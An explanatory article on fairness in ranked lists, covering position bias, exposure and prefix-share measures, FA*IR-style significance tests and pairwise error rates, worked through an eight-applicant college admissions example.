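# Fairness in Ranking: Given Scores, Learned Rankers and Pairwise Comparisons

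## Why ranking people differs from classifying them

Fairness in ranking is the part of computer science that studies whether ordered lists treat the people or things on them justly. Universities rank applicants, recruiting software ranks job seekers, and search engines rank web pages. Readers usually start at the top of a list and stop before the end, so a high place is an advantage. The field took most of its first ideas from work on fair classification, which concerns yes-or-no decisions such as whether to grant a loan. Much of the difficulty in fair ranking comes from the ways a ranking differs from a series of such decisions.

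*Fairness in Ranking*, a survey by Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), uses a small example from college admissions. Eight applicants (b, c, d, e, f, k, l and o) each have three marks from 1 to 5, one for high-school grades and one each for the verbal and mathematics parts of the SAT, a standardised US college admission test. An admissions officer adds up each applicant's marks and gets scores of 14, 12, 11, 10, 8, 7, 6 and 4, in that order. The officer then interviews the top four, highest score first. Half of the applicants (d, f, k and o) are women, but d is the only woman interviewed.

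Replacing e with f gives women two of the four places and lowers the summed score from 47 to 45. The officer may want more, because the first two interviews would still go to b and c, both men. Suppose women must hold their share, rounded down, of every prefix (initial stretch) of the list. Then d must also move above c, making the order b, d, c, f. This move changes neither the summed score nor who gets an interview. It matters only if second place is worth more than third, a question that doesn't arise in a yes-or-no decision.

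### The rules for classifiers

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to a class, such as "interview" or "reject". Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), gives the standard definitions of two fairness criteria. Equal selection rates, also called demographic or statistical parity, means the classifier accepts the same share of every group. Equal error rates, or equalized odds, means the share of truly qualified people it accepts is the same in every group, and so is the share of unqualified people it accepts.

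American employment law has its own version of the selection-rate rule. Under the four-fifths rule, a hiring procedure looks suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) traces the rule to federal guidelines of 1978. The officer's shortlist fails this test because 25% of the women and 75% of the men get an interview, a ratio of one third.

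Researchers began to apply such rules to lists in earnest around 2017, when Yang and Stoyanovich proposed comparing group shares at successive prefixes, and Zehlike and colleagues published a method that guarantees a minimum share in each prefix. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, proposed dividing up readers' attention instead of places. Fang, Singh and Tao (2024), in *Fairness in Search Systems*, count 7 papers on fairness in search for 2014, 28 for 2017 and 51 for 2023. They also point out that Robertson's 1977 work, which set out the principle that a search system should sort documents by their probability of being relevant, already discussed how applying that principle blindly could produce unfair rankings.

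### What breaks when the rules meet a list

A classifier with a pass mark of 10 accepts b, c, d and e. If a ninth applicant scores 13, the classifier accepts the newcomer too, and e still passes. If the applicants are instead ranked for four interview places, the newcomer comes second, c, d and e each drop one place, and e loses the interview although e's own record has not changed. Zehlike and colleagues regard this dependence between candidates as the crucial difference between classification and ranking.

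A fixed number of places makes the equal-error rule hard to apply. Suppose that six of the eight applicants would do well at the college. With only four places, at least two of the six will be wrongly rejected, however good the ranking is. The officer also cannot correct one group's error rate alone. A classifier can accept one more woman without changing any man's result, but in a ranking someone else must lose a place to make room for her.

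Places also differ in value. Readers give more attention to higher places regardless of who holds them, a tendency called position bias. It is hard to measure because better candidates usually rank higher to begin with, so raw clicks mix the two effects. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports that on a platform for one-off work shifts, the chance that a user marks an offer as a favourite drops by about 10 percentage points between place 1 and place 16. Nobody had shuffled the order, so part of the drop may reflect better offers at the top. Thumbtack, an online marketplace for hiring professionals, did shuffle its search results for a time. Using that data, *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) estimates a large bias that falls off fairly steadily down the page, though it is much smaller than the company had inferred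 from unshuffled data.

Singh and Joachims show how position bias can magnify a tiny difference in merit. Three men with relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75 apply for a software job, where relevance means the share of employers who would find the candidate suitable. Sorting puts all three men first. The groups differ by 0.03 in average relevance, but under a standard curve for how attention declines with rank, the men's places are worth 0.71 on average and the women's 0.39, which is 45% less. (Singh and Joachims print 30%; the larger figure follows from their own formula.)

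A ranking must put even two equally good candidates in different positions. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) describes one remedy, which is to let them take turns in the higher position over a series of rankings until each has had attention in proportion to merit.

Attention is only a step towards the outcome candidates care about. Recruiters read further down a list than people searching the web, but position still influences them, according to research reviewed in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's own experiment, participants shortlisted one or three people from lists of ten or twenty, and balanced visibility for European and non-European candidates did not necessarily produce balanced shortlists.

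A selection rate also requires a cutoff between people who are selected and people who are not, and a ranked list can be cut after any place. The officer plans four interviews but might stop after two, or hold a fifth if someone drops out. Here is the four-fifths test on the original sorted list at each possible stopping point.

| Interviews end after place | Women interviewed (of 4) | Men interviewed (of 4) | Women's rate divided by men's |
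|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (b) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (c) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 (d) | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 (e) | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 5 (f) | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 6 (k) | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 7 (l) | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 8 (o) | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |

The list passes only if the officer sees six people or all eight. No order could pass if the officer sees just one person, because that person belongs to one group. With so few people, one interview moves a group's rate by 25 percentage points, and Ferrara warns that comparing a single ratio with a fixed threshold raises false alarms in small groups.

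The problem persists with larger numbers, though the evidence here is modest. Yashwant and colleagues, most of them at a staffing company, had language models write résumés for 100 invented candidates across five job openings and then add cues of sex, age, disability and the like. The cues did not change the make-up of the top places or the error rates by more than the audit's tolerances. Two measures that take account of order, the average change in rank and a standard index of ranking quality, gave borderline results. One of these results concerned the résumés with no added cue, so some of what the measures pick up may be noise. Economists who test for discrimination have also tended to overlook order. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) observes that the literature has concentrated on binary decisions, while a site like LinkedIn gives recruiters an ordered list.

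### Three kinds of starting information

How much anyone can do about an unfair ranking depends on the information used to produce it. Ranking by the sums of marks above is score-based ranking, in which a known formula gives every candidate a number and the ranker only has to sort. If the marks are skewed, the order is skewed too, and nobody can tell from the scores alone.

Learning to rank starts without a scoring formula. The office has features for each applicant (grades, test marks, interests drawn from the essay) and, for some of them, a label recording how good they turned out to be. It trains a model to predict the label from the features, then sorts new applicants by the prediction. Zehlike and colleagues rework their example this way, with new labels for promise in a science or engineering degree: 9 for b and c, 8 for d, 7 for e and o, 6 for l, 5 for f and 1 for k. They draw b, c,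 e, f, k and o at random for training and keep d and l for testing. By chance, no woman among the six has a higher label than any man, though o ties with e. A model could easily learn to use sex as a predictor, and would then place l, a man, above d, a woman, although d's label is 8 and l's is 6. Nobody intended that bias, and the labels of the full group do not support it.

The third situation offers neither scores nor features. Suppose that the readers of applications compare two files at a time and record only which they prefer. Ranking from pairwise comparisons means recovering an order from these records. *Fair Pairs* (Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner, 2024) notes that people often find these judgements easier to make consistently than marks on a scale. However, eight applicants make 28 pairs, and the readers will probably not get through all of them. A stronger applicant sometimes loses by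 chance. The results may even form a cycle, with d preferred to e, e to f, and f to d, so that no order agrees with all of them. To get an order, researchers usually assume that each candidate has a latent quality, an unobserved merit that makes wins more likely, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

| Starting information | For the eight applicants | What is missing | Can it place someone new? |
|---|---|---|---|
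| A score for each candidate | The sums 14, 12, 11, 10, 8, 7, 6, 4 and the formula behind them | Any check of the score against true merit | Yes, as soon as the newcomer has marks to add up |
| Features and labelled examples | Marks and essay interests for all; labels for b, c, e, f, k and o | Labels for the people to be ranked | Yes, by prediction |
| Comparison outcomes only | Records such as "b over c" or "f over e" | Scores, features, and usually many of the 28 pairs | No, the newcomer has to go through comparisons first |

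The second and third rows are easy to confuse because a learning-to-rank model can also train on preferences between pairs. The two settings differ in whether candidates have features, which a model needs to generalise to candidates it has not seen. In all three settings, a fairness method also needs a group label, which records, for example, whether a candidate is a man or a woman.

### Before, during or after

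Researchers group remedies by the stage at which they intervene. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by giving the women in the training set more weight. In-processing changes the training, typically by adding a penalty for unfairness to the loss function. Post-processing re-orders the finished list without changing the data or the model, as the officer did by exchanging e for f. Score-based ranking involves no training, so Zehlike and colleagues instead group interventions by whether they act on the scores, the formula or the ranked outcome.

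Ferrara sets out the usual trade-offs. Pre-processing works with any model but can destroy legitimate, useful patterns. In-processing typically gives the best balance between accuracy and fairness, though each method fits only certain models. Post-processing suits systems that can't be inspected or are too expensive to retrain, but it may reduce the quality of the output. Zehlike and colleagues add that only post-processing can guarantee a protected group, meaning one that a fairness rule is meant to shield from disadvantage, its share of the list that readers see, because a model trained to be fair may not stay fair on new candidates. They also warn that courts may object to a change made at the moment of decision, citing the American case *Ricci v. DeStefano*.

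For rankings, there is reason to doubt that in-processing has the advantage. Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026), in *Scoring Is Not Enough*, prove that a model which scores candidates one at a time cannot reach every achievable balance of usefulness and fairness, even with unlimited data and access to the group label. Suppose there are two groups, A and B, whose members are all equally good. A fixed score without ties must put either all the As or all the Bs first. Take a list with one A and two Bs, and give the first three places the attention weights 1, 0.5 and 0.39. The gap between the groups' average attention is 0.56 with the A first and 0.36 with the Bs first, so the Bs should go first. With two As and one B, the As should go first. A candidate's score stays the same from list to list, but the fairer order depends on who else is in the list. Adding randomness to the scores does not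 solve the problem. Post-processing works on the whole list, so it avoids this particular limit.

Re-ranking also needs very little input. Ahnert and colleagues stress how much ranking from pairwise comparisons differs from ranking with given scores or learned rankers, yet they could apply re-ranking methods from those two settings to it, because these methods work on a finished order, however it was produced.

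### Two assumptions about group differences

Whether the officer *should* exchange e for f depends on what the scores mean. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the qualities a decision-maker would like to judge, such as ability or perseverance, from the measurements that stand in for them. Nobody can observe the qualities themselves, so calling a procedure fair requires an assumption about how the measurements relate to them. The paper describes two such assumptions. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that people who are close in true merit are also close in measured merit, up to a small error. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups have essentially the same distribution of true merit, so a measured difference between them comes from how merit is measured.

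SAT scores illustrate how the choice affects a ranking. According to a Brookings report that Zehlike and colleagues quote, the average mathematics score among 2015 test-takers was 598 for Asian, 534 for white, 457 for Latino and 428 for Black students, out of 800. On the view that what you see is what you get, a college may treat these gaps as differences in readiness and rank accordingly. On the view that all are equal, the gaps are distortions and a ranking that reproduces them is unfair. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that some verbal questions work differently for African-American students, which supports the second view for at least part of the test.

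They acknowledge, however, that a test might measure present preparation quite accurately when the preparation itself reflects bad schools and poverty. Their "we're all equal" therefore covers both the view that the groups do not differ and the view that they do, but that the decision should proceed as if they did not because the causes lay outside the applicants' control. The two views make quite different moral claims but use the same mathematics.

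Which kind of fairness rule works depends on what we assume about the measurements and the groups. Friedler and colleagues prove that if measurements are accurate, treating people with similar measurements similarly also treats people with similar merit similarly. Giving groups equal outcomes avoids discrimination if the groups are equal, but discriminates against the better-performing group if they really differ.

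Among the eight applicants, the women average 7.5 points and the men 10.5. Suppose that the groups are equal and that the whole three-point gap is an error that affects every woman equally. Adding three points back gives d 14, f 11, k 10 and o 7. Now b and d tie at the top, followed by c with 12 and f with 11. The interviews go to b, d, c and f, the same four in the same order as under the every-prefix rule, though such a close match is partly luck with these numbers. The re-ranked list is more accurate on this assumption, but if the original scores were right, e has lost an interview to a weaker candidate.

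Designers of fairness methods take a side here, whether or not they state it. In the tutorial *Fairness in Ranking*, Stoyanovich, Zehlike and Yang (2023) observe that methods that include a measure of merit in their definition of fairness generally lean towards "what you see is what you get", while those that leave merit out lean towards "we are all equal". Several methods have a parameter that adjusts the balance between the two views, which leaves the decision to whoever sets it.

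## Fair shares of places and of attention

The simplest fairness measures for rankings use only the order and a group label for each candidate. They compare how many places, or how much of the readers' attention, each group gets. Other measures also use the candidates' scores. Sorted by score, the eight applicants stand in the order b, c, d, e, f, k, l, o, so the women (d, f, k and o) hold places 3, 5, 6 and 8.

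### Counting places

If the cut-off is known in advance, one can compare each group's chance of getting above it. In *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026) take the share of the disadvantaged group that reaches the top k and subtract the share of the other group that does, so zero means parity. One woman in four and three men in four get an interview, which gives a gap of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. The order within the top four does not affect this figure.

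The stricter rule from the admissions example requires women to hold half of the first k places, rounded down, for every k. That means 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 women in the prefixes of length 1 to 8. The score order has 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4, so it falls short at places 2 and 4.

A rule of this kind gives only a yes or a no. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, wanted to know how far a list departs from proportionality, with departures near the top counting for more. Their normalized discounted difference, or rND, is

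rND = (1/Z) × the sum, over i = 10, 20, 30, …, of (1/log₂ i) × |protected group's share of the first i places − its share of the whole list|

The divisor Z is the largest value the sum could take for a list of that length and make-up, so rND runs from 0 (fairest) to 1 (least fair).

A list of eight is too short to reach the first cut-off, so for the applicants we count every place and use the discount 1/log₂(i + 1), since log₂ 1 is zero. The score order then gets 0.72. The alternating order b, d, c, f, e, k, l, o gets 0.44, the best possible for these eight people, because the person in first place belongs to only one group. If we count only the even places, the alternating order gets a perfect 0 and the score order still gets 0.72. The choice of cut-offs therefore matters a lot in short lists.

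Yang and Stoyanovich also propose rKL, which replaces the absolute difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of proportions. It works with more than two groups, and it is smoother, which makes it more convenient for training a model. Halving a gap roughly quarters the divergence, so rKL gives less weight to small gaps. When they sorted the records of nearly 7,000 criminal defendants by number of prior arrests and compared black defendants with the rest, rND was 0.23 and rKL only 0.04. Both measures treat a surplus and a shortage alike, so neither figure shows which group ranked higher.

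Yang and Stoyanovich's third measure, rRD, compares the ratio of protected to other candidates in each prefix with the ratio in the whole list. They set the ratio to zero when either count is zero, so an all-female prefix gets the same ratio as an all-male one. They conclude that rRD makes sense only when the protected group is a minority and the list does not favour it.

Researchers still use rKL. Pelegrina and Pelissari use it alongside the simple gap, and *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025) estimates it at places 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 of search results when the group labels are unknown.

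### Allowing for luck

A fair procedure can produce a lopsided list by chance. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, therefore test whether a shortage is too large to put down to luck. They imagine someone building the list from the top by tossing a biased coin. With probability p, the next place goes to the best remaining protected candidate, and otherwise it goes to the best remaining candidate from the other group. The number of protected candidates in the first k places then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of seeing m or fewer is

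F(m; k, p) = the sum, over j = 0 to m, of C(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j places out of k. A prefix fails if this chance is no greater than a significance level α, which Zehlike and colleagues set at 0.1. The whole list fails if any prefix does. The user has to supply p, and it may come from a law or a voluntary commitment. Zehlike and colleagues mention Spain's rule that women must make up at least 40% of candidates in larger voting districts.

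With a target of one half, three tosses produce no women with probability 1/8 (0.125), so an all-male top three passes. Four tosses produce none with probability 1/16 (0.0625), so the top four must include at least one woman. The probability of at most one woman is 7/64 (0.109) in six tosses and 8/128 (0.0625) in seven, so one woman is enough in the top six but not in the top seven.

| Length of prefix | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
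|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the score order | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Half of the places, rounded down | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Minimum to pass the binomial test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The score order passes the test at every place, although women get only one interview in four. If a fair coin decided each of the four interviews, one woman or none would be chosen 31% of the time, so a single list like this is weak evidence of bias, though it could still be unfair. If the same officer interviewed one woman or none in each of ten successive years, the probability of this happening by luck would be about 1 in 110,000, yet all ten lists could pass. Because the test is applied to one list at a time, it can easily miss a persistent moderate bias.

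Zehlike and colleagues tried the test on search results from XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries. In January 2017 the top ten for "economist" had one woman, in first place, and the top ten for "copywriter" had one woman, in seventh. The top ten for "market research analyst" had two men. With a target of 0.4 for whichever sex was in the minority, a list passes only if it has at least one person of that sex in the first five places and two in the first nine. The copywriter list fails at place 5 and the economist list at place 9. The analyst list passes, but it would fail with a target of 0.5.

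A list of k places involves k tests, and each is another chance for a fair list to fail. If coin tosses produced the list from a large pool of candidates, the minimums above would wrongly reject it 9.4% of the time over eight places, 12.9% over nine and 14.6% over twelve. The error grows more slowly than it would for independent tests, because successive prefixes share most of their members. Zehlike and colleagues correct for it by lowering the threshold for each test until the overall error rate falls to 10%. For a target of one half, the threshold for each test becomes 0.031 for a list of 40 places, 0.021 for 100 and 0.0084 for 1,500. *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups* (2020) gives a faster way to find the corrected threshold when there is only one protected group. The eight-place table needs no correction, since its error rate is already below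 10%.

The coin model has a weakness that matters for small pools. The chance of drawing a woman stays at one half however many women have already gone, as if the pool could never run out. Zehlike and colleagues assume at least k candidates from each group, which for our applicants holds only up to the fourth place. Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *hyperFA\*IR*, replace the coin with a draw from the actual pool without putting anyone back, which gives the hypergeometric distribution. An all-male top three then has probability 4/8 × 3/7 × 2/6, or 0.071, instead of 0.125. Before any correction, the minimums for the eight applicants become 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The score order still passes, with nothing to spare at places 3, 4 and 5. (A random order of the eight would fail somewhere 11% of the time, so the correction would relax these minimums slightly.)

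According to Cartier van Dissel and colleagues, the two models diverge once the list includes more than about a tenth of the pool. To correct for multiple tests, they shuffled the pool many times, recorded the most extreme result in each shuffle, and set the threshold so that only 10% of shuffles failed. They applied both models to students ranked by grades at an elite university that had expanded its intake from poorer families. In one cohort, women were over-represented nearly everywhere except at the very top, and all of them had appeared by about 70% of the way down, leaving only men in the remaining places. A fair draw would produce a list this extreme only 1.7% of the time. The binomial model did not flag it, because under that model a long run of one group at the end is expected once the other group runs out. Both models flagged another cohort, in which students from poorer families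 were under-represented.

### Counting attention

A list can give each group its share of places and still give one group the better places. Singh and Joachims therefore measure exposure, the attention a candidate can expect to receive. They weight each place by how much attention readers give it. A candidate's exposure is the sum, over all places, of the place's weight times the candidate's probability of being ranked there. In a fixed list, this is the weight of the candidate's own place. A group's exposure is the average exposure of its members.

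With the usual weight, 1/log₂(rank + 1), the eight places have exposures of 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39, 0.36, 0.33 and 0.32. The men hold places 1, 2, 4 and 7, so their mean exposure is 0.60. The women's mean is 0.39, or 65% of the men's. This calculation, like the ones before it, uses no scores.

Measuring exposure lets a group that is underrepresented near the top of a list make up for it lower down, which the binomial test does not allow. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich point out in *Fairness in Ranking, Part II* that a list which fails the test at any place is unfair whatever comes afterwards, whereas attention adds up over the whole list. A list that begins with four men fails at place 4, even if the next four places go to women.

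Even so, better later places can't always make up for missing first place. If b stays first and the other three men take the last three places, the women's mean exposure is still only 97% of the men's. With this discount and four people in each group, the group that holds first place always has the higher mean exposure, so no single order of these applicants gives the two groups equal exposure.

### Attention in proportion to merit

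An officer who trusts the scores may think it right that the men get more attention, since their mean score is 10.5 and the women's is 7.5, but would want to know whether they get more than their scores warrant. Singh and Joachims propose dividing each group's mean exposure by its mean merit, here its mean score. The men get 0.057 of exposure per point and the women 0.052, so the ratio of women's to men's is 0.91, compared with 0.65 for exposure alone.

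The two figures measure different things. The 0.65 compares the attention the two groups receive, and it counts as unfair only if both deserve the same attention, as the "we're all equal" assumption implies. The 0.91 compares the attention they receive with the attention their scores merit, which takes the scores at face value. Women receive 35% less attention than they should on the first view and 9% less on the second. Data about the list itself cannot settle which shortfall is the right one.

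Three orders that the officer might use show how the measures pull apart.

| | Score order: b, c, d, e, f, k, l, o | With e and f exchanged: b, c, d, f, e, k, l, o | Alternating: b, d, c, f, e, k, l, o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the top four | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Places where women have less than half, rounded down | 2 and 4 | 2 | none |
| Binomial test | passes | passes | passes |
| rND over all eight places (0 is fairest) | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
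| Women's exposure divided by men's | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| The same, per point of score | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.09 |

The alternating order satisfies the strictest rule about places, but women still get only 78% as much attention as men because a man is ranked first in every pair. Relative to their scores, though, women get 9% too much attention.

Exact proportionality to the scores would require a lottery. With d in third place the ratio is 0.91, and moving d above c raises it to 1.04. If the officer puts d second 68% of the time and third otherwise, the average ratio is exactly 1.

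In Singh and Joachims's example, the relevance of the six job seekers differs by only a few hundredths, and giving men and women equal exposure lowers a standard measure of ranking quality by only 0.4%. But the equal-exposure rule ignores merit, so if the three women had relevance 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, it would produce the same ranking, with an unsuitable person in roughly every second place. Dividing exposure by the relevance scores takes merit into account, but if the scores are biased, it builds that bias into the definition of fairness.

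A third rule is based on clicks instead of attention. Singh and Joachims multiply each candidate's exposure by relevance to get expected clicks, and require each group's clicks to be proportional to its mean relevance. If the applicants' scores stand in for relevance, the women's ratio of clicks to mean relevance is 0.62 of the men's. This is lower than 0.91 because a strong candidate near the top gets both more attention and a better chance that the attention leads to a click.

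All of these ratios assume that the score scale has a meaningful zero. The applicants' marks run from 1 to 5. If the college graded the same work from 0 to 4, every total would drop by 3, the order would stay the same, and the mean scores would become 7.5 for men and 4.5 for women. The ratio of exposure per point would then be 1.08 instead of 0.91, and a list that seemed to give women too little exposure would seem to favour them. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2022) lists insensitivity to such rescaling among the properties that a good measure should have, since engineers routinely rescale scores before using them.

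### Rotation and lotteries

If b and c both have a 9 for promise in science, but a fixed list always puts b first and c second, c gets only 63% as much attention as b. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, adopt the principle that equally relevant items should have equal expected exposure in a given search. A fixed ranking breaks this rule whenever two items are equally relevant. Varying the order so that b and c each come first half the time satisfies it, because each then gets 82% of first place's attention on average.

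Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, share attention fairly by rotating positions over a series of rankings. They call the series fair if the ratio of total attention received to total relevance is the same for every individual. To measure unfairness, they put both totals on a common scale and sum the absolute differences between them over all individuals. Their method reorders each new ranking to shrink these accumulated differences while keeping the ranking's quality at or above a chosen limit. Even if the limit allows no loss of quality, the method can still reorder ties.

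If the attention each person receives is proportional to their relevance, so is the attention each group receives, so meeting this standard for individuals also meets it for groups. Fairness between groups does not guarantee fairness between individuals, however. Singh and Joachims note that when they balance exposure between men and women, attention still drops steeply from one man to the next.

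Rotation can't always reach exact proportionality, though. Candidate o has 4 of the applicants' 72 points, so its proportional share is 0.22 of the total exposure of 3.95. But even last place gives 0.32, so o will always get too much and the others, taken together, too little. This happens because the logarithmic discount falls so slowly towards the bottom of the ranking. If there is reason to suspect that the scores are biased and no confident way to correct them, Biega and colleagues suggest giving everyone equal attention instead, which is the special case in which all relevance scores are the same.

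Lotteries do a similar job within a single search. Singh and Joachims compute the probability that each candidate should stand in each place, and then draw an order at random that respects those probabilities. Diaz and colleagues measure how well such a lottery does against an ideal one. Suppose that m of the n items are relevant. The ideal lottery puts the relevant items in the first m places in random order and the rest below them, also in random order. This gives each item a target exposure. The error is the sum of squared differences between actual and target exposure, which splits into

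error = disparity − relevance + a constant

where disparity is the sum of squared exposures and is high when a few items get most of the attention, and relevance is high when attention goes to relevant items. A fixed list with all the relevant items on top does as well as possible on relevance and badly on disparity. Complete shuffling gives the least disparity and very poor relevance. By varying the amount of randomness between these extremes, Diaz and colleagues trace a curve of the trade-off for each system and compare systems by the area under it.

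They prefer to measure each search separately because a system that rotates people across different searches might make up for giving someone too little attention by ranking them high in a search where they are a poor match.

Both remedies suit platforms that produce many rankings, such as ride-hailing apps or job sites, but the college interviews only once a year. A lottery gives b and c the same chance of the first interview, but only one of them gets it, and the other can't expect a turn next year. Lotteries can also confuse users, since the order may change when they repeat a search. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that each user keeps seeing the same order while different users see different ones.

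### Where the measures disagree

Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, tested whether fairness measures agree on which systems are fairer. They used four book recommenders serving 5,000 users, and three sets of 14, 23 and 5 scholarly search systems from a public evaluation of fair ranking. They then ordered the systems from most to least fair according to each measure. The orders differed substantially, and measures that agreed on one dataset often disagreed on another.

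Later work has not resolved the problem. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) studies a related question, whether recommenders serve their users equally well, and compares individual and group measures of fairness. It counts two measures as interchangeable if their rankings of the models have a correlation above 0.9, where 1 means full agreement. No individual measure consistently met that standard with any group measure. The only group measure that always correlated strongly with an individual one had correlations of 0.71 to 0.79. *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (2026), a draft on rankings with ties, still finds no clear criterion for choosing among the measures in the literature.

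The measures are supposed to differ, which partly answers this objection. A count of places and a ratio of attention to merit measure different things, and an officer should decide which one matters before computing anything. But measures with the same general aim also diverge, and Raj and Ekstrand could not tell which design choices were responsible. For a single ranking without scores, they lean towards comparing a group's share of total attention with its target share. Among the applicants, women get 39% of the attention against a target of 50%. The calculation works with several groups, uncertain labels and different discounts.

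The discount is an open choice, and the survey by Zehlike and colleagues notes that the base of its logarithm need not be 2. Changing the base doesn't affect ratios between groups, because it multiplies every weight by the same number. The shape of the discount curve matters much more, as the score order shows.

| How attention falls down the list | Women's exposure divided by men's | The same, per point of score |
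|---|---|---|
| Halves at every place | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Only the four interviews count, all equally | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Logarithmic, as above | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Falls by a tenth at every place | 0.80 | 1.12 |

The women get far too little attention on either view of merit if readers are impatient, but more than their scores warrant if readers are patient. Diaz and colleagues also consider readers who may stop once they find a suitable candidate, in which case c's exposure depends on how good b is. A large platform can measure how attention falls instead of assuming it, as the experiments with shuffled search results show. A college with one officer and eight applicants can't, but it can report its result under several discounts. If the verdict changes with the discount, as it does here for exposure per point, the college should not rely on it.

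Small groups cause problems for nearly every measure. With a target of one tenth, a list with no protected candidate in the first 21 places passes the uncorrected binomial test, because random selection at that rate would produce such a list 11% of the time. Raj and Ekstrand found that ratio-based measures can become infinite or undefined when a group has few or no candidates in a list. They dropped the prefix measures from their experiments because of such edge cases and missing labels.

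Values are also hard to compare between lists. Schumacher and colleagues tested eleven measures against thirteen properties and found that most satisfied only a few. None of the place-based and exposure measures they tested in simulations kept the same range when the length of the list or the size of the protected group changed. The best possible rND for the eight applicants is 0.44, but the same alternating pattern in a list of 1,000 would get about 0.02. A university that ranks 50 applicants one year and 500 the next therefore can't treat a drop in rND as progress.

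The hypergeometric test partly solves this, since it accounts for the sizes of the pool and the group, and its result is a probability that means the same thing for lists of any length. But it treats every difference beyond chance as unfair, whatever the candidates' merits. A minimum number of places doesn't guarantee equal treatment of suitable people either. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) gives an example in which two groups have the same expected number of relevant candidates, yet FA\*IR's lists contain far fewer relevant candidates from one group than from the other.

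## Equal error when pairs are put in order

Another family of measures is based on mistakes rather than shares. These measures test whether the ranker puts the better of two candidates first equally often for each group. They require a true order, or at least true labels, to check the list against.

Under the earlier assumption that all four women's marks are three points too low, the true totals are 14 for b and d, 12 for c, 11 for f, 10 for e and k, 7 for o and 6 for l. The officer's score order is still b, c, d, e, f, k, l, o. Pairing every man with every woman gives 16 mixed pairs. Counting all of these pairs regardless of merit, the man ranks above the woman in 12.

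To account for merit, we leave out the two mixed pairs whose members are equally good (b with d, and e with k). The woman is better in seven of the remaining pairs and the man in the other seven. The scores put all seven pairs in the right order when the man is better, but only four when the woman is better, because they place c above d, e above f and l above o. The order within each group is still perfect, because an error that lowers every woman's marks equally does not change the order among the women. Checking the women's and men's lists separately would therefore not reveal the error.

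### Parity between pairs

Counting 12 in 16 requires only the list and the group labels. Kuhlman, VanValkenburg and Rundensteiner (2019), in *FARE*, call the two shares (0.75 for the men and 0.25 for the women) Rank Parity, and want them to be about equal. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, call the same requirement pairwise statistical parity, and think it useful when two groups are so different that nobody can sensibly compare their members' merit. It is the equal-selection-rate rule for classifiers, with "stands above" in place of "is accepted".

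Pairwise parity gives the bottom of the list as much weight as the top. Although men hold the first two places in the order b, c, d, f, k, o, e, l, it meets parity exactly because each group is ahead in eight of the mixed pairs. Kuhlman and colleagues see an advantage in covering the whole list, since the lowest-ranked institutions may lose their funding. To locate a disparity, they compute their measures inside a window that slides down the list and average the gaps between the groups.

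With three or more groups, parity can fail without any group having the advantage over all the others. Cui, Pan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* that A may have the advantage over B, B over C, and C over A. In the list A, B, C, B, C, A, C, A, B, for example, A ranks above B in five of their nine pairs, and so do B above C and C above A.

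### Counting right and wrong pairs

Putting two candidates in order is a yes-or-no decision, so error rates from classification carry over to pairs. For any two groups G and H, Narasimhan and colleagues define

accuracy(G > H) = P(the ranker puts x above y, given that x is truly better, x belongs to G and y belongs to H)

In the score order, accuracy(women > men) is 4/7 and accuracy(men > women) is 7/7. Cross-group equal opportunity requires the two to be equal. It is named after equal opportunity for classifiers, which keeps only the part of equalized odds about qualified people. With pairs, equal opportunity and equalized odds are the same rule. If the question is "does the woman rank higher?", 4/7 is the true positive rate and 7/7 is the true negative rate. If the question is "does the man rank higher?", the two rates are swapped.

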